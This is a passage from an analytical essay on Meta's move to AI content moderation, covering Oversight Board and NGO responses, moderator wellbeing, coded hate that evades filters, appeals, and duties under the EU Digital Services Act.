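The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions independently, responded within days of the March announcement and saw large potential benefits. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the board's four co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) list fewer wrongful removals, better explanations for users, enforcement on a scale that people can't reach, and better moderation in languages with little training data. The co-chairs say that all of these depend on the systems meeting Meta's goals.

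AI moderation appeals to platforms partly because they can expand it quickly. Meta says it can increase its systems' capacity in any language as needed. After an attack or a disputed election, a platform can't hire hundreds of Tigrinya speakers overnight, but it can run more copies of a model. However, the extra copies have no more information about the event than the first. A meme about an attack that happened yesterday may refer to names and places that the model has not encountered in that context, and every copy would misinterpret it in the same way. Aswad and colleagues ask whether safeguards can keep pace with fast-breaking crises.

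Money is another motive, although Meta denies that it is the main one and points to quality instead. The Financial Times expects the shift to save billions of dollars a year, according to The Decoder. Both motives could be at work, but a company that mainly wants quality would keep human reviewers in the languages and policy areas where they still do better than AI.

The strongest argument for automation may be that reviewing seems to harm people. Spence and DeMarco found distress among moderators, whereas a model, as far as anyone knows, is not hurt by viewing pictures of mutilated bodies. Much of the work also goes to contractors in poorer countries. Harrison Dupré notes that Sama, Meta's longtime contractor in Kenya, has faced accusations of running a sweatshop for minimally paid moderators.

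In the previous section's worked example, people working without a large model would review 108,000 posts a day, of which 9,000 (8%) are hateful. With the model, they would review 12,105, of which 2,700 (22%) are hateful. Moderators would see 70% less hateful content in total, but each remaining moderator would see nearly three times as much per hour. Since distress tends to be worse with frequent exposure, a platform that automates should probably also shorten shifts or rotate tasks. Moderators who lose their jobs no longer have to see the material, but they also lose their income, and some may already be ill from the work.

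### Missed hate and wrongful removals

Along with the benefits they list, Aswad and the other co-chairs warn that AI systems "still struggle with the nuances of sarcasm, humor and coded language". They urge Meta to publish its test results for different cultures and conflict zones, and offer the Board as an independent assessor. The Board would gain influence from that role, but the request for published results is sound regardless of who does the assessing.

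On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board opened a public consultation on the use of large language models in content moderation. The Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) describes research meant to produce industry-wide guidance on using these models in ways that protect free expression, reduce harm and meet human rights standards.

One of the responses, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), came from CyberWell, a nonprofit that monitors antisemitism online. It supports using the models, which CyberWell expects to enforce rules on a larger scale and free people for difficult cases. Its examples show how much the models would have to interpret. In an AI-generated video on Instagram, Adolf Hitler dances in front of Auschwitz under the text "6 million" and a juice box emoji, which stands for Jews because "juice" sounds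 like "Jews". A model has to identify Hitler and Auschwitz, connect the number to the Holocaust, and recognize the pun. An Arabic post praising an attacker put dots between the letters of words, which is enough to evade a filter that looks for exact spellings.

These examples show that people design such posts to get past automated systems. CyberWell does not report testing a language model on them, so they don't show how often one would fail. A current model might detect the hate in the video, where the picture, number and emoji all suggest the same meaning, and still miss the emoji when somebody posts it alone under a photograph of a synagogue. Hate can also appear in places that a test of single images doesn't cover, and CyberWell asks platforms to check usernames, comments, audio and animated images posted as replies.

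CyberWell also recommends training models on examples labelled by subject experts, sending context-dependent cases to human reviewers, especially after violent incidents, and regularly reporting error rates and appeal results. It has an interest in the first recommendation because it is a partner of Meta, TikTok and YouTube and builds datasets and evaluation tools for platforms. It monitors posts using the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's working definition of antisemitism, so a model trained on its labels would learn that definition even if it differed from the platform's written policy.

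ECNL worries more about what the models remove. In *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (2025), it cites research in which language models were more likely to unfairly flag posts from minorities and activist groups, and it warns that confident wrong answers can lead to arbitrary censorship. ECNL partly blames training data with too little material about protest and dissent. This is plausible, given how badly some models handle reclaimed slurs and counterspeech, although those results varied widely between models.

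The nearest comparison for Meta's automation of moderation is X, formerly Twitter, which dismantled much of its trust and safety operation after Elon Musk bought it in 2022. APC reports findings by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that the use of slurs for gay men rose by 58% and of slurs for transgender people by 62%. But X also reinstated suspended accounts, and Musk dismissed moderation as censorship, so nobody can isolate the effect of losing staff. Meta might lose less by automating than its critics fear, because it is replacing reviewers' work, while X largely gave it up.

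### A few models behind many platforms

ECNL also objects that a handful of language models now shape public debate on many platforms with almost no democratic accountability. A joke that one forum's moderators misunderstand and remove can stay up on forums with different moderators, but if all the forums use the same model, they may all remove it.

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) compares how often models refuse requests to produce political material about different jurisdictions. It concludes that applications built on many major models could be spreading restrictions that reflect some governments' efforts to suppress criticism. However, the study tests what models will write, and a model that refuses to write a satire of a president might still leave one up when moderating. To find out, the Board would need to give models finished posts and a moderation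 policy.

Platforms that share a model can still moderate differently, because each can give it a different policy. How much this prevents uniform moderation depends on how closely the model follows each policy, and the evidence on that is mixed. Meta's switch from Gemini to Muse Spark makes it less dependent on Google, but it also means that Meta controls the rules, the model that applies them and the tests of that model.

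### Appeals

In 2020, when the pandemic pushed platforms towards automation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, argued that automated moderation should be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. It revisited that position in July 2026 in new articles by York and McSherry (2026), *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, whose shared title drops the call for it to be temporary. If automation is permanent, appeals become more important. The second article's title adds that "accountability must keep pace", and it begins with leaked figures on the mistakes of Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content.

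Meta says that users can still appeal any action against their posts or accounts. It promises that people will make the final decision when someone appeals against losing an account, but makes no such promise for a single post. An AI support assistant now tells users why a post was removed, what their options are and how an appeal is progressing. This may well be quicker than searching help pages, but it doesn't help the user if the model that removed the post also decides the appeal.

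Appeals are also a poor measure of errors. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts, and users appeal 100 of the removals and win 80. Counting successful appeals gives 80 mistakes, less than a tenth of the real number. If appealing becomes harder, the count falls further and the system appears to improve.

### Duties under the EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act, as adopted in 2022, lets a platform remove a post without human involvement, but it gives users legal rights and imposes duties on the platform when it does so.

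Article 17 entitles the author to a clear and specific statement of reasons, which must give the facts the platform relied on, the law or platform rule that the post broke, and how to challenge the decision. The platform must also disclose whether it used automated means to find the post or to decide on it. With narrow exceptions, such as bulk commercial spam, the duty covers demotion as well as removal. Meta would therefore have to notify each author in the EU if it made harmless posts nearly invisible, as its insider described. A language model could write a fluent explanation that meets the formal requirements but does not give the real reason for the decision.

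Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly reports on automated moderation, including its purposes, its safeguards, and indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. Under Article 42, very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report every six months, break the accuracy indicators down by official EU language, and state how many human moderators they employ for each language. Facebook and Instagram are both in this group.

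Such reports could test what Meta's employees say about Polish or Greek, for instance, but not about Arabic, Hindi or Amharic, which are not official EU languages. The Act also sets no minimum accuracy, and a single error rate that combines scams, nudity and hate would have the same weakness as Meta's 13%.

The EU's Digital Services Act goes furthest in requiring human involvement in its rule on complaints. Article 20 gives users at least six months to challenge a decision free of charge, whether the platform removed their post or left up a post they reported. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and the platform may not rely on automation alone. Small companies are exempt. The article sets no minimum time for reviewing a case, so approving a model's recommendation after five seconds might count as human involvement. Users who still disagree can go to a certified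 dispute settlement body under Article 21, but its decisions do not bind the platform.
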